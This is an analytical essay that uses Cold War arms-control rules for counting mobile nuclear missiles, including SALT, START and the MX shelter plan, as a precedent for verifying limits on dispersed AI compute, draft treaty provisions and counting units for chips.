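# Arms control rules for mobile missiles as a precedent for verifying dispersed AI compute

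## Why mobile missiles were hard to count, and why AI compute may pose the same problem

Between 1972 and 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, negotiated limits on their long-range nuclear missiles. The main weapon was the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range above 5,500 kilometers. Some ICBMs sat in underground silos, which satellites could photograph and count. Others rode on road vehicles or trains, and the two governments needed different ways to determine how many of these mobile ICBMs the other side had.

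AI compute may pose a similar problem. Compute is the processing capacity that AI systems need, and it comes from specialized chips that companies now concentrate in very large data centers. No treaty limits it. If states ever agree on limits and also come to fear attacks on these data centers, they will have reason to spread the chips across many sites. Whoever verifies the agreement would then have to count chips that their owners want to hide.

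### Silos, vehicles and satellites

A silo is a reinforced concrete shaft with a missile inside. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) sorts Cold War nuclear weapons by how easily an enemy could find them and how easily it could then destroy them. Silos were easy to find. Both superpowers had spy satellites by the early 1960s, and their analysts also used other evidence. Soviet intelligence, for example, searched US congressional testimony for large Air Force construction budgets in remote parts of Montana and Wyoming, then sent agents to talk to local contractors. This took years, but the delay hardly mattered because silos don't move. Silos were also hard to destroy. Only a very near burst could break the concrete, and builders spaced the shafts so that one warhead could destroy at most one of them.

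Better guidance eroded that protection. Doubling a missile's accuracy makes it about four times as lethal, and from the 1970s a single ICBM could carry 8 to 12 warheads, each in theory able to destroy one silo. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a motive to fire them early, and its rival knows this. Bracken cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

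Putting missiles on vehicles is another way to gain survivability, the ability of a force to keep working after an attack. A road-mobile missile is carried flat on a heavy truck, which serves as its launcher, as a silo does for a fixed missile. To fire, the crew stops, steadies the truck and raises the missile upright. The truck has none of a silo's armor, so one accurate conventional warhead can destroy it if the attacker knows where it is. A satellite picture taken the day before won't show its location if it moved overnight. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 42 Scuds, truck-mounted missiles with a much shorter range than an ICBM, into Israel. American aircraft and cruise missiles destroyed virtually all of Iraq's fixed targets, but neither the United States nor Israel could find the Scuds before launch. According to Bracken, the worldwide shift to mobile missiles began with that war.

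In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-25, a road-mobile ICBM with one warhead, and the SS-24, a rail-mobile ICBM with ten. According to Woolf (2013), in *The New START Treaty*, a report for the US Congress, Americans worried that US forces would not be able to locate or target these missiles in a war, and that US intelligence might not be able to count them well enough to verify a limit. They also worried that the Soviet Union might stockpile hidden missiles, either to reload its launchers or for a breakout, a rapid rise above the agreed limit.

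Movement makes missiles hard to count for much the same reason it makes them hard to attack. Suppose a satellite photographs four launchers in a forest on Monday and four in another forest, 200 kilometers away, on Thursday. The country could have four launchers, eight or many more. Silos don't move, so four in one place and four in another always make eight. Cold War satellites passed over only at intervals, so analysts couldn't follow a truck from one picture to the next. They also couldn't see spare missiles stored under a roof.

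### Knowing how many without knowing where

A government verifying a limit on mobile missiles needs to know how many the other side has. But it is also the possible attacker from whom the other side must hide each missile's location. The limit is therefore tolerable only if the verifying government can learn the number of missiles without learning where they are.

Inspectors can, at least in principle, count a country's mobile missiles without learning where they are. Suppose a country builds all its mobile missiles in one factory with one gate, and declares that it has 40 when the treaty takes effect. Over the next few years, foreign inspectors at the gate see 25 new missiles leave and record their serial numbers. They also watch workers cut up 15 old ones. The country now has 40 + 25 − 15 = 50 missiles. This calculation doesn't use the missiles' locations, so the inspectors know the total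 but have no list of targets to give their air force.

The sum will be wrong if the declared 40 is false or if a second factory exists. Serial numbers give some protection against both. If inspectors at one base find a missile whose number is not on the list, they know it is illegal without having to visit any other base. A country that cheated would have to keep every illegal missile away from every place open to inspection.

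START, the 1991 treaty, used all of these parts. As Woolf describes it, a fence surrounded the assembly plant, and every vehicle big enough to hold an item limited by the treaty left through one monitored gate. The parties listed serial numbers, which the treaty calls "unique identifiers", in a shared database, and they destroyed surplus missiles by set procedures. However, the database also contained locations, so number and location were not wholly separate, and each side had to notify the other when mobile ICBMs moved between facilities or left their main bases for an exercise. The owner therefore gave up some concealment, which matters a good deal when the items are targets, to make the count more reliable.

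After 15 years of recording missiles as they entered and left the Russian force, the United States had far more confidence in its count. It had begun the START talks by proposing to ban mobile ICBMs, but by New START in 2010 it agreed with Moscow that these missiles could strengthen stability because they made Russia's forces more survivable.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, both countries gather most of their evidence through national technical means, which are their own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections were added from the 1980s. Each government judged the other's compliance for itself, with no neutral agency to rule on it, and took its doubts to a joint commission (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms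 Control*). Both sides aimed to detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond, and did not expect to catch every violation.

Verification of mobile missiles could meet that standard because each side still had thousands of warheads, so a handful of hidden missiles would have changed little. *Verifying START*, a study from the Arms Control Association, therefore predicted high confidence in detecting any significant cheating, even though it acknowledged that mobile ICBMs were harder to count than missiles in silos. For AI, nobody has settled what would count as a significant violation, and a single hidden site might matter much more than a single hidden missile.

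Five agreements supply most of the precedent, and they treat mobile missiles in quite different ways.

| Treaty | Signed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) | 1972 | Joined an interim agreement on offensive arms to a treaty limiting missile defenses |
| SALT II | 1979 | Set further limits on strategic arms, but never entered into force |
| INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) | 1987 | Eliminated a whole class of shorter-range missiles and banned their future deployment |
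| START (Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) | 1991 | Allowed each side 6,000 warheads, at most 1,100 of them on mobile ICBMs; expired in 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | Allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, with no separate limit for mobile ICBMs |

### Data centers as targets

An AI chip is a specialized processor that developers use in large numbers to train and run AI models. A data center is the building, or group of buildings, that supplies the chips with power, cooling and network connections. During training, the chips create a model by processing enormous quantities of data for weeks or months and gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers. They must exchange results constantly, which is a strong reason to put them close together. Running a model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. Separate copies of a model can run in separate buildings,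 so running a model is much easier to spread out than training one.

Most AI compute sits in large data centers, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to threaten. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state that built superintelligence alone, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate all others or lose control of it. Rivals would see both outcomes as threats to their survival and would act before the project was complete, with sabotage escalating from covert interference in training runs to physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They doubt that burying data centers would protect them for long, and they favor building them far from cities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025)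 suggests that states under such threats might dismantle data centers and chip factories, much as earlier powers dismantled weapons under START.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious threshold for an attack, because he expects progress to come in many small and uneven steps, and he fears that two powers watching each other for the critical moment would misread what they saw. He proposes that they promise not to attack and make their AI infrastructure resilient by hiding, dispersing and hardening it. His model is the secure second strike of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's inability to disarm the other.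 His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the same history and also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

Mazarr's objection is strongest if there really are hundreds of targets. If a rival cared only about the few sites able to train the most advanced models, the list would be far shorter, and dispersal would lengthen it. A government's armed forces can also prepare for sabotage without the government adopting the sabotage doctrine. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of the doctrine, points out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it. An owner of compute who assumes a rival is doing this will want protection whether or not the doctrine is right.

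Others see dispersal as the danger. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that distributed computing and concealed or underground data centers could make AI projects harder to see and to strike. A reader defending the mutual sabotage doctrine replied beneath their essay that states might for that reason agree to keep their compute centralized and disclose its amount and location. Such an agreement would be much easier to verify, but it would require each state to leave its most valuable industrial sites exposed on purpose. The Soviet Union refused a comparable request when it rejected a ban on mobile ICBMs.

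Physical attacks on data centers have already happened. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported direct strikes on two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a drone that landed nearby. Fire, water and loss of power added to the structural damage. *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (TechSpot, 2026) reported an unconfirmed Iranian claim of a further attack in July, with cruise missiles, on what Iran described as Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. In September, Amazon announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, which *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026) attributed to the March drone strikes.

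Iran's strikes hit general cloud facilities in a war zone, and nothing in the reports suggests that Iran meant to stop anyone from training a model. But the strikes clearly showed that data centers are vulnerable. Amazon's guards, fences and cameras are there to keep out intruders, and Chan cites Mike Chapple, an IT professor, who says such buildings are massive and hard to hide. In Bracken's terms, a large data center is easy to find, like a silo, and easy to destroy, like a truck. The strikes also showed the value of dispersal, since most customers of the Emirati sites moved their work to other regions, while data held only in Bahrain was lost.

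### Many sites, movable sites and hidden sites

Mazarr's advice to hide, conceal and disperse runs together measures that have very different effects on a verifier.

Compute spread across many fixed sites poses the mildest version of the counting problem. Amazon already divides each of its 39 regions into at least three zones, physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another, so that other buildings can take over when one fails. An attacker would need more weapons to destroy them all, but every building stays where a satellite can find it, so counting the buildings is like counting silos. Counting the chips is harder, because a roof conceals whether a hall holds a thousand or fifty thousand.

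The closest counterpart to the mobile ICBM would be a movable computing site, perhaps chips in containers that a truck or ship could carry from place to place. Wherever it stopped, it would need a large supply of power, cooling and a fast network connection, far more than a missile truck needs. These requirements leave traces and limit where the site can stop. Movable sites therefore look better suited to running models than to training the largest ones. A verifier who relied on pictures would again face the puzzle of the two forests, and would need some record of the items themselves.

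A hidden site is one whose existence the owner conceals. It may be fixed, like a data center under a mountain. The Emirates are considering underground data centers after the strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, but a buried site that a state has listed under an agreement would be a well-protected declared site, not a hidden one. Under START, a missile missing from the list was a violation even if it stood in plain view, while a listed mobile ICBM could legally be out on exercise even though the other side did not know where it was at that hour.

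Chips are easier than missiles to move without being noticed. Moving the first stage of an ICBM takes a large vehicle, but a few people with a van can take chips out of one fixed, declared building and install them in another. The first building stays on the list of declared sites and looks the same in satellite images.

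## Choosing between a ban, an exemption and a limit

Before negotiators can write rules for counting something that moves, they have to decide whether to allow it at all. They can leave it out of the agreement, ban it, or permit a limited number and verify that the limit is kept. The United States and the Soviet Union tried all three with mobile ICBMs between 1972 and 1991.

### Left out in 1972, banned on paper in 1979

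The *Interim Agreement* (1972), the half of SALT I that covered offensive weapons, barred both sides from starting to build additional "fixed" land-based ICBM launchers, so it did not cover mobile ones. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), an American research organization, the Soviet delegation argued that a freeze should not apply to systems neither side had, and it also opposed a ban in any later treaty. The US delegation wanted a ban because mobile launchers would be hard to verify. The agreement provided for no inspections, so each side would have had to find the launchers with its own national technical means. Each side promised only not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal things from them.

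Six days before the signing, the US delegation withdrew its proposal for an explicit ban and agreed to leave the question to later talks. It added that the United States would consider any deployment of operational land-mobile launchers during the agreement "inconsistent with the objectives of that Agreement".

This warning had little legal weight. The heads of both delegations initialed a set of agreed statements. They also recorded common understandings, in which one side made a statement and the other accepted it. For example, when the US ambassador, Gerard Smith, stated that silos could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, the Soviet minister Vladimir Semenov replied that this matched the Soviet understanding. The statement on mobile launchers is listed separately as a unilateral statement, and the record shows no Soviet reply. The Soviets knew how the United States would view a deployment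 but had promised nothing. The United States didn't threaten to withdraw, although on May 9 it had named the failure of follow-on talks as possible grounds for leaving the treaty on missile defenses.

The exemption did no immediate harm, since neither side had mobile ICBMs in service. But the Soviet Union could legally go on developing them, and by the time of START it had mobile missiles that it wanted to keep.

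SALT II temporarily took a firmer line. In its *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (1979), each side agreed not to deploy mobile ICBM launchers or flight-test ICBMs from them. The test ban was easier to verify than the deployment ban, because satellites and radars can detect a flight test much more easily than a truck in a forest. The Protocol was to run only through December 31, 1981, after which an agreed statement in the text of SALT II (1979) would have put mobile launchers under the same limits as other ICBM launchers. The negotiators had postponed the choice between a ban and a limit by about two and a half years. The ban never became legally binding, because the Protocol was to take effect on the same day as the treaty, which never entered into force.

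The treaty itself separately banned one missile, the SS-16, a Soviet ICBM designed for a mobile launcher. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy it, and not to produce its third stage, its reentry vehicle (the part that carries the warhead through the atmosphere) or the device for targeting that vehicle. The parts mattered because the SS-20, a mobile missile of shorter range that SALT II did not limit, used the first two stages of the SS-16. With a stock of third stages, the Soviet Union might have converted SS-20s into SS-16s. Some American officials later suspected it of keeping SS-16s despite the ban.

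### Two hundred missiles and 4,600 shelters

The United States was meanwhile planning a mobile missile of its own. In 1979 President Carter approved a scheme for 200 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, and 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Crews would move each missile among its own 23 shelters, along with dummies that looked and weighed the same, so that Soviet observers could not tell which shelter held the real one.

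The shelters favored the defender because an attacker would have had to hit all 23 to be sure of destroying one MX, using at least 23 warheads to eliminate the missile's ten. One accurate warhead might have been enough against an MX in an ordinary silo. Destroying the whole force would have taken at least 4,600 warheads.

The planners also had to let the Soviet Union count the missiles without sending inspectors. Crews would assemble each missile and its launcher in a designated open area, where satellites could record the work. They would then take it along a special road to its group of 23 shelters and close the road with a barrier, so that nobody could bring in a second missile without visible construction work. From time to time, they would open ports in the shelter roofs so that Soviet analysts could confirm from satellite pictures that only one of the 23 shelters held a missile. The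 crews could then shuffle the missile again, making the pictures useless for targeting.

In theory, this plan came close to letting a rival count the missiles without locating them. It was never tested in practice, because President Reagan canceled the shelters in 1981.

In 1989 the US government was still considering a version of the idea, called "movable" ICBMs, with vertical shelters like silos. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to President George H. W. Bush, included it in a package of decisions on START that he sent with a *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft) to President Bush*. Scowcroft's staff thought movable ICBMs would be far harder to verify than ordinary mobile missiles, because a country could quickly convert the empty shelters into hardened launchers and load them with spare missiles. Carter's horizontal shelters would have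 been less convenient to convert, but they raised a similar problem, because a country that builds 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles has 4,400 empty ones ready for a breakout.

### How the proposed ban became a limit

In 1985 the Reagan administration proposed that START ban mobile ICBMs. A violation of a ban is easier to prove than a violation of a limit, because a single photograph of a mobile ICBM is enough. Under a limit of 100, the analyst would also have to account for 100 others.

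A *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1989), which Scowcroft sent to Bush that June, gives the American reasons for a ban. The main one was that mobile missiles were hard to count. US intelligence estimates were very uncertain for Soviet road-mobile missiles and even more so for rail-mobile ones, which added to the worry about hidden stocks for reloading or breakout. Targeting was another reason in the staff papers, because each additional Soviet mobile missile was another mobile target that US forces had to be able to threaten. Finally, American officials doubted that domestic politics would ever let them deploy mobile missiles of their own, in which case the United States would give up nothing by accepting a ban.

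The Soviet Union would not agree to a ban. It was already deploying two types of mobile ICBM, and it offered instead to limit the warheads on such missiles to 1,600. The United States had promised to reconsider its position if someone could devise an effective way to verify a limit. The two sides were already discussing how to count mobile ICBMs while the United States still officially wanted to ban them. Instructions to the US delegation after the Moscow summit of 1988, which are now in the Reagan Library, included a paper on "common ground" in verifying these missiles.

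US silos had become so vulnerable that in April 1989 Bush decided to move MX missiles out of them and onto trains, and to develop a small road-mobile ICBM, nicknamed Midgetman. This made the American position awkward, because his government was now asking Congress to buy the kind of weapon it was proposing to ban.

More fundamentally, Scowcroft's staff thought that measures that made mobile missiles easier to count would also expose them to attack. They wrote that this dilemma might be "insuperable" if the United States insisted on detecting virtually any cheating. They suggested aiming to detect only militarily significant cheating, but noted that deep cuts in weapons would make this harder. An extra 500 hidden weapons probably don't matter if each side has 10,000, but they might matter a great deal if each has 1,000.

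Some critics thought no limit could work. *Mobile Missile Deal Is Shot Full of Holes*, a June 1989 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that there was "simply no way to verify such limitations" and that permitting any mobile missiles would make significant cheating much easier.

Richard Cheney, the secretary of defense, wanted to keep the proposed ban for now. In a memorandum attached to Scowcroft's note, he argued that once Washington agreed to permit mobile missiles, it would lose its leverage to make Moscow accept effective verification. He also thought Congress would be more willing to pay for American mobile missiles if it knew the administration would never sign a treaty giving the Soviet Union a monopoly. Scowcroft likewise advised Bush to keep the position until Congress acted and the verification problems were closer to a solution.

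In September 1989, Secretary of State James Baker announced that the United States would drop its demand for a ban on mobile missiles once Congress funded a US one, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Not Dragging Feet but Is Cautious on New Arms Pact*. That funding was far from certain. The Senate had approved Bush's plan for two mobile missiles unchanged, but the House coalition behind them collapsed, according to *The ICBM Problem Rolls On* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

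By then the American agencies had considered what limit to propose. They mainly wanted to keep the Soviet mobile force no larger than the one they planned to build, and most of their reasoning had little to do with verification. Fifty MX missiles on trains would carry 500 warheads and Midgetman would add more, so 800 was the lowest limit that would fit both programs. START, signed in July 1991, set the limit at 1,100 warheads.

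Bush canceled the US mobile ICBM programs on September 27, 1991, two months after START was signed, as Koch recounts in a paper on the presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 and 1992. Cheney had warned against ending up with a purely Soviet mobile force whose limits nobody could verify. The force was purely Soviet, but START provided for extensive verification of it. His holding out may have helped to secure those provisions. However, the Soviet Union had already accepted inspectors at a factory gate under the 1987 INF Treaty, so it may have been willing to accept them again anyway.

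### Gathering chips into declared sites

Negotiators working on AI compute would face the same choice. They could copy SALT I and limit only large data centers, exempting small or movable sites. That would be simple to verify as long as nobody used the exemption, but would give states a reason to use it.

The most detailed proposal comes close to the opposite choice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans AI training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than the amount used to train many advanced models in 2025. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24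 operations would need approval. No government has adopted the draft.

Article V of the draft, on chip consolidation, applies to any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory and put them in facilities declared to a central technical body. It would also submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval, except in emergencies.

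The draft sets no maximum number of sites. But states may not spread their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the technical body can order them to consolidate further. Owners of smaller sets of chips may keep them elsewhere if they don't network them into larger ones or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. The rule against rotation would forbid a shuffle like the one planned for the MX missile.

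Large data centers could stay where they are, under their existing owners. Scher and colleagues expect sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to continue in place once they have the necessary security and monitoring. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger facilities, and their owners would access them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The threshold of 16 is based on how long that many chips would take to complete a banned training run. Running at half its peak speed with low-precision arithmetic, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, a banned run of 10^24 operations takes about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years. Larger clusters would finish much sooner, and an appendix to the draft sets out a staged timetable for finding clusters, starting with the largest.

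| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time needed for 10^24 operations | When the cluster should be registered |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. But the timetable doesn't quite fit the treaty text, because Article V gives states 120 days to deal with every cluster above 16 chips, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest. The longer period is more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

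The calculation also shows why dispersal is a concern. If ten separate sets of 16 chips could work together without losing speed, they would finish a banned run in 73 days, and no set would be large enough to need declaring. Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research into methods of distributed training that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. SALT II's ban on making the SS-16's third stage worked in a similar way, because both rules restrict something needed to turn permitted items into forbidden ones.

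Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for gathering the chips. First, inspectors can't check how chips are being used unless they know where the chips are, and the security features on current chips are too weak for reliable remote monitoring. Second, consolidated chips are easier to watch and disable, and a state that expects others to disable its chips has less to gain from a breakout. Article XII authorizes any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including sabotage, seizure and military strikes on AI hardware.

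START has been cited as a precedent because it required both sides to exchange the coordinates of their strategic arms. That supports registering AI compute much better than it supports gathering it together, because START let mobile missiles leave their bases and disperse in a crisis. Without that freedom, the missiles would have lost most of their military value.

### Would the gathered chips be too exposed?

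Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse compute raises an obvious objection to this draft, though he was not responding to it. Each state would give its main rival a list of the buildings that hold nearly all its AI chips, update it every 90 days, and sign a treaty that permits attacks on those buildings. The technical body could not withhold anything from the United States or China.

The safeguards against a false accusation are weak. A party may act on its own judgment of the evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and its decisions require consensus, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. Under these rules, a government that distrusted the other would have good reason to keep some chips off the list at hidden sites, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

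The best reply is that chips and missiles serve different purposes. A nuclear force has to survive an attack because its owner relies on it to strike back. Under the draft, chips would mostly run existing models. A country that lost them would lose money and important services, but it would still have its nuclear weapons. Its rival would therefore gain little by attacking data centers that operated within the rules. An attack would become tempting only if a state began a forbidden project, which is when Scher and colleagues want an attack to be possible.

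They also believe that intelligence services can probably already locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The register would give an attacker little new information about sites of that size. The added exposure would mainly affect smaller clusters, which are hard to find today and would have to move into larger buildings.

This reply is persuasive only if running existing models has little strategic value. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have become far more capable since then. If a country's armed forces, cyber defenses or research came to depend on them, losing the chips could be a serious military defeat, and the case for dispersal would look much more like the case for mobile missiles. The draft partly accounts for this by allowing less intrusive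 checks at sensitive military and intelligence sites, but those sites would still be on the register.

The choice also depends on timing. In 1972 neither superpower had mobile ICBMs to give up, but by 1989 the Soviet Union had two types in the field. Most AI compute is still concentrated, so states would give up less by accepting a rule against dispersing it now than they would after spending heavily on protected sites. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about secret state facilities, which they thought probably did not yet exist on a large scale. But starting early doesn't guarantee agreement, since Moscow rejected a ban in 1972 even though it had nothing to dismantle.

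If states refuse to gather their chips, the remaining option is a limit that permits dispersal but keeps the chips countable. Copying the MX plan's shuffle would not be enough, because working chips, unlike a missile in a shelter, draw power and give off heat. At Scher and colleagues' figure of 700 watts per H100, a hall with 10,000 of them uses 7 megawatts for the chips alone, so an observer could tell a full hall from an empty one. An owner could disguise the empty halls with electric heaters, but each would then use as much power as a full hall. The shuffle could therefore protect chips held in reserve much more cheaply than chips in use.

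A limit on dispersed compute would therefore need a way to check chips wherever they are. Scher and colleagues accept that gathering the chips might become unnecessary if they had secure built-in mechanisms for remote monitoring. Drawing on an earlier study, they estimated that developing these mechanisms would take another two to five years, and that producing new chips or retrofitting old ones would take further time.

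## Choosing the unit and writing the counting rules

START allowed each side 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs, but satellites cannot see warheads because they sit inside the nose of a missile. Soviet missiles also traveled inside sealed tubes called launch canisters. The negotiators therefore agreed on counting rules, which fixed how much an observed object counted toward a limit, whatever it held. An agreement on dispersed compute would need similar rules, because satellites cannot see the chips inside a building.

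### Launchers that are never empty

The *START I Treaty* sets its main limits in Article II and the rules for counting toward them in Article III. Every deployed launcher counted as holding one missile, even when it was plainly empty. Otherwise a government accused of exceeding the limit could have replied that some of its launchers were empty, and the other side would have had to check every one. Under a second rule, a missile taken off its launcher but kept at the same base still counted as being on the launcher, so it was not counted again as a spare.

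The rules for canisters followed the same logic. A canister counted as holding a missile from the day it left the plant where the missile was loaded until the missile was fired or removed for destruction. Training dummies and museum pieces were exempt. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* points out a weakness: dummies could legally be anywhere, and a canister holding a dummy looked the same in satellite images as one holding a missile. If the Americans saw a canister in a forbidden place, they would have to ask about it, and the Soviets might have to offer a visit to prove that it held no missile.

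The two governments counted warheads by attributing a fixed number to each type of missile. The SS-25 counted as one warhead and the SS-24 as ten, so the limit of 1,100 warheads would have allowed 110 SS-24s, or 100 of each missile. The treaty used "warhead" for this counting unit and "reentry vehicle" for the physical object.

The number of reentry vehicles attributed to a new type of missile was the largest number it had released, or simulated releasing, in a flight test. A country could therefore test a missile with two and later load it with eight, so the negotiators added a minimum, known as the 40 percent rule. For example, if a new missile can carry a payload of 1,100 kilograms and its lightest tested reentry vehicle weighs 100 kilograms, 40 percent of the payload is 440 kilograms. That is enough for 4.4 reentry vehicles, so the missile counts as carrying at least four. Modern missiles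 use about half their payload for reentry vehicles, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its designs were less efficient.

The number of warheads attributed to a missile was also a limit, since neither side could test or deploy a missile with more. The rules undercounted bombers, however. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles usually counted as ten warheads although it could carry up to 20, and Soviet bombers were undercounted in a similar way. Each side could therefore have roughly 1,500 weapons that weren't counted. Both governments knew the size of this gap and accepted it. A counting rule can be inaccurate as long as both sides get the same number from the same observation.

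START also used more than one unit. Besides limiting warheads, it allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and a total missile payload of 3,600 metric tons. A country that replaced many small missiles with a few very large ones would have reduced its missile count but increased its total payload.

### Spare missiles and the four-hour rule

Even a perfect count of launchers doesn't show how many missiles a country could fire, because a crew with spare missiles can reload a mobile launcher. Spare launchers are a separate danger, because a country could combine them with spare missiles to enlarge its force.

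Article IV therefore limited each side to 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers and 110 non-deployed mobile launchers. Article V banned "rapid reload". The companion *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* defines this as reloading a mobile launcher less than four hours after a missile has left it, or a silo less than 12 hours after.

A ban on something that crews would do only in wartime is hard to verify in peacetime, so the negotiators also restricted what crews would need to do it. A mobile missile base could keep no more than two spare missiles of each type, stored apart from its spare launchers. Most other places that held spares had to be at least 100 kilometers away. Each side could own only 30 of the trucks that carry missiles to road-mobile launchers and load them. Each side could also have no more than 50 storage and repair sites, because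 a fixed quota of inspections would be of little use if the spares could be in any of several hundred buildings.

START limited spare missiles for mobile launchers but set no overall limit on spares for silos. New START dropped the mobile limit too. In *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, published soon after the signing, Ford (2010) complained about this change. The new treaty allowed 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, but did not count stored missiles toward that limit. Ford thought this mattered little for silos, whose locations are known and closely watched. He was more worried that a Russian mobile launcher could travel with any number of spare missiles.

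### Four units for compute

Missile negotiators could count launchers, because a launcher holds one missile. Compute has no equally convenient unit, and each of the obvious candidates has a serious defect.

The simplest unit is the chip. Inspectors can count chips and read their serial numbers, and fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, partly for this reason. But a plain count treats a new chip and a much slower old one as equal, so owners could increase their computing power within the limit by replacing old chips.

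The counting rules also have to define an AI chip. US export controls have used total performance, performance relative to the chip's size, and whether the maker markets it for data centers, and the government had to revise its first definition. Scher and Thiergart warned that people might one day pool gaming processors for training, which would bring private homes into the verification problem. By July 2026, Pluralis Research had pooled such processors for training. *Agora* (2026) describes its 40-day training run on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics processors on ordinary internet connections. Each machine held only part of the model, so an inspector who seized one would not have found a working model.

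Weighting chips by performance deals with the replacement problem. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does this weighting by expressing every cluster in H100-equivalents. A chip has no single speed, though, because it runs faster with less precise arithmetic, and its memory and network links can matter as much as its arithmetic. A state could design a chip that scores badly on the agreed test but works well in practice, much as it could have flight-tested a missile with fewer reentry vehicles than the missile could carry. A minimum score based on something harder to disguise, such as the chip's power consumption, could serve the same purpose as the 40 percent rule.

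A site's electrical capacity is the easiest unit to observe from outside. *AI data centers*, a public database from the American research group Epoch AI, estimates the power and computing capacity of large sites from satellite images and permits. However, most data centers do other work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI used less than 20 percent of data center power in 2024. Small sites are also easy to miss. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and the world already had around 500 data centers above 10 megawatts.

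The number of operations used in training most closely matches what a training limit is meant to control, but nobody can see it from outside. A verifier would need reliable records of what the chips had done, and getting them is a problem of workload verification.

All four units lose their meaning over time, at different rates. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, and that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. If both trends continue, a fixed limit loosens as follows.

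| Fixed limit on | Yearly growth in what the limit allows | Growth after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 3 times | 27 times |
| Performance-weighted chips | 3 times | 27 times |
| Number of chips | More than 3 times, since newer chips are faster | More than 27 times |
| Electrical capacity | Up to 4.8 times | Up to 111 times |

The last row assumes that owners always replace their chips with the newest ones, which few would do. Even so, electrical capacity clearly goes out of date fastest as a unit, because better chips and better algorithms both increase what the same amount of power can do.

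A limit on operations still applies when hardware improves, but developers can exceed it in less time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The original run took 90 to 100 days. Monthly inspections might have caught it in progress, but could easily miss a run that lasted little more than a day.

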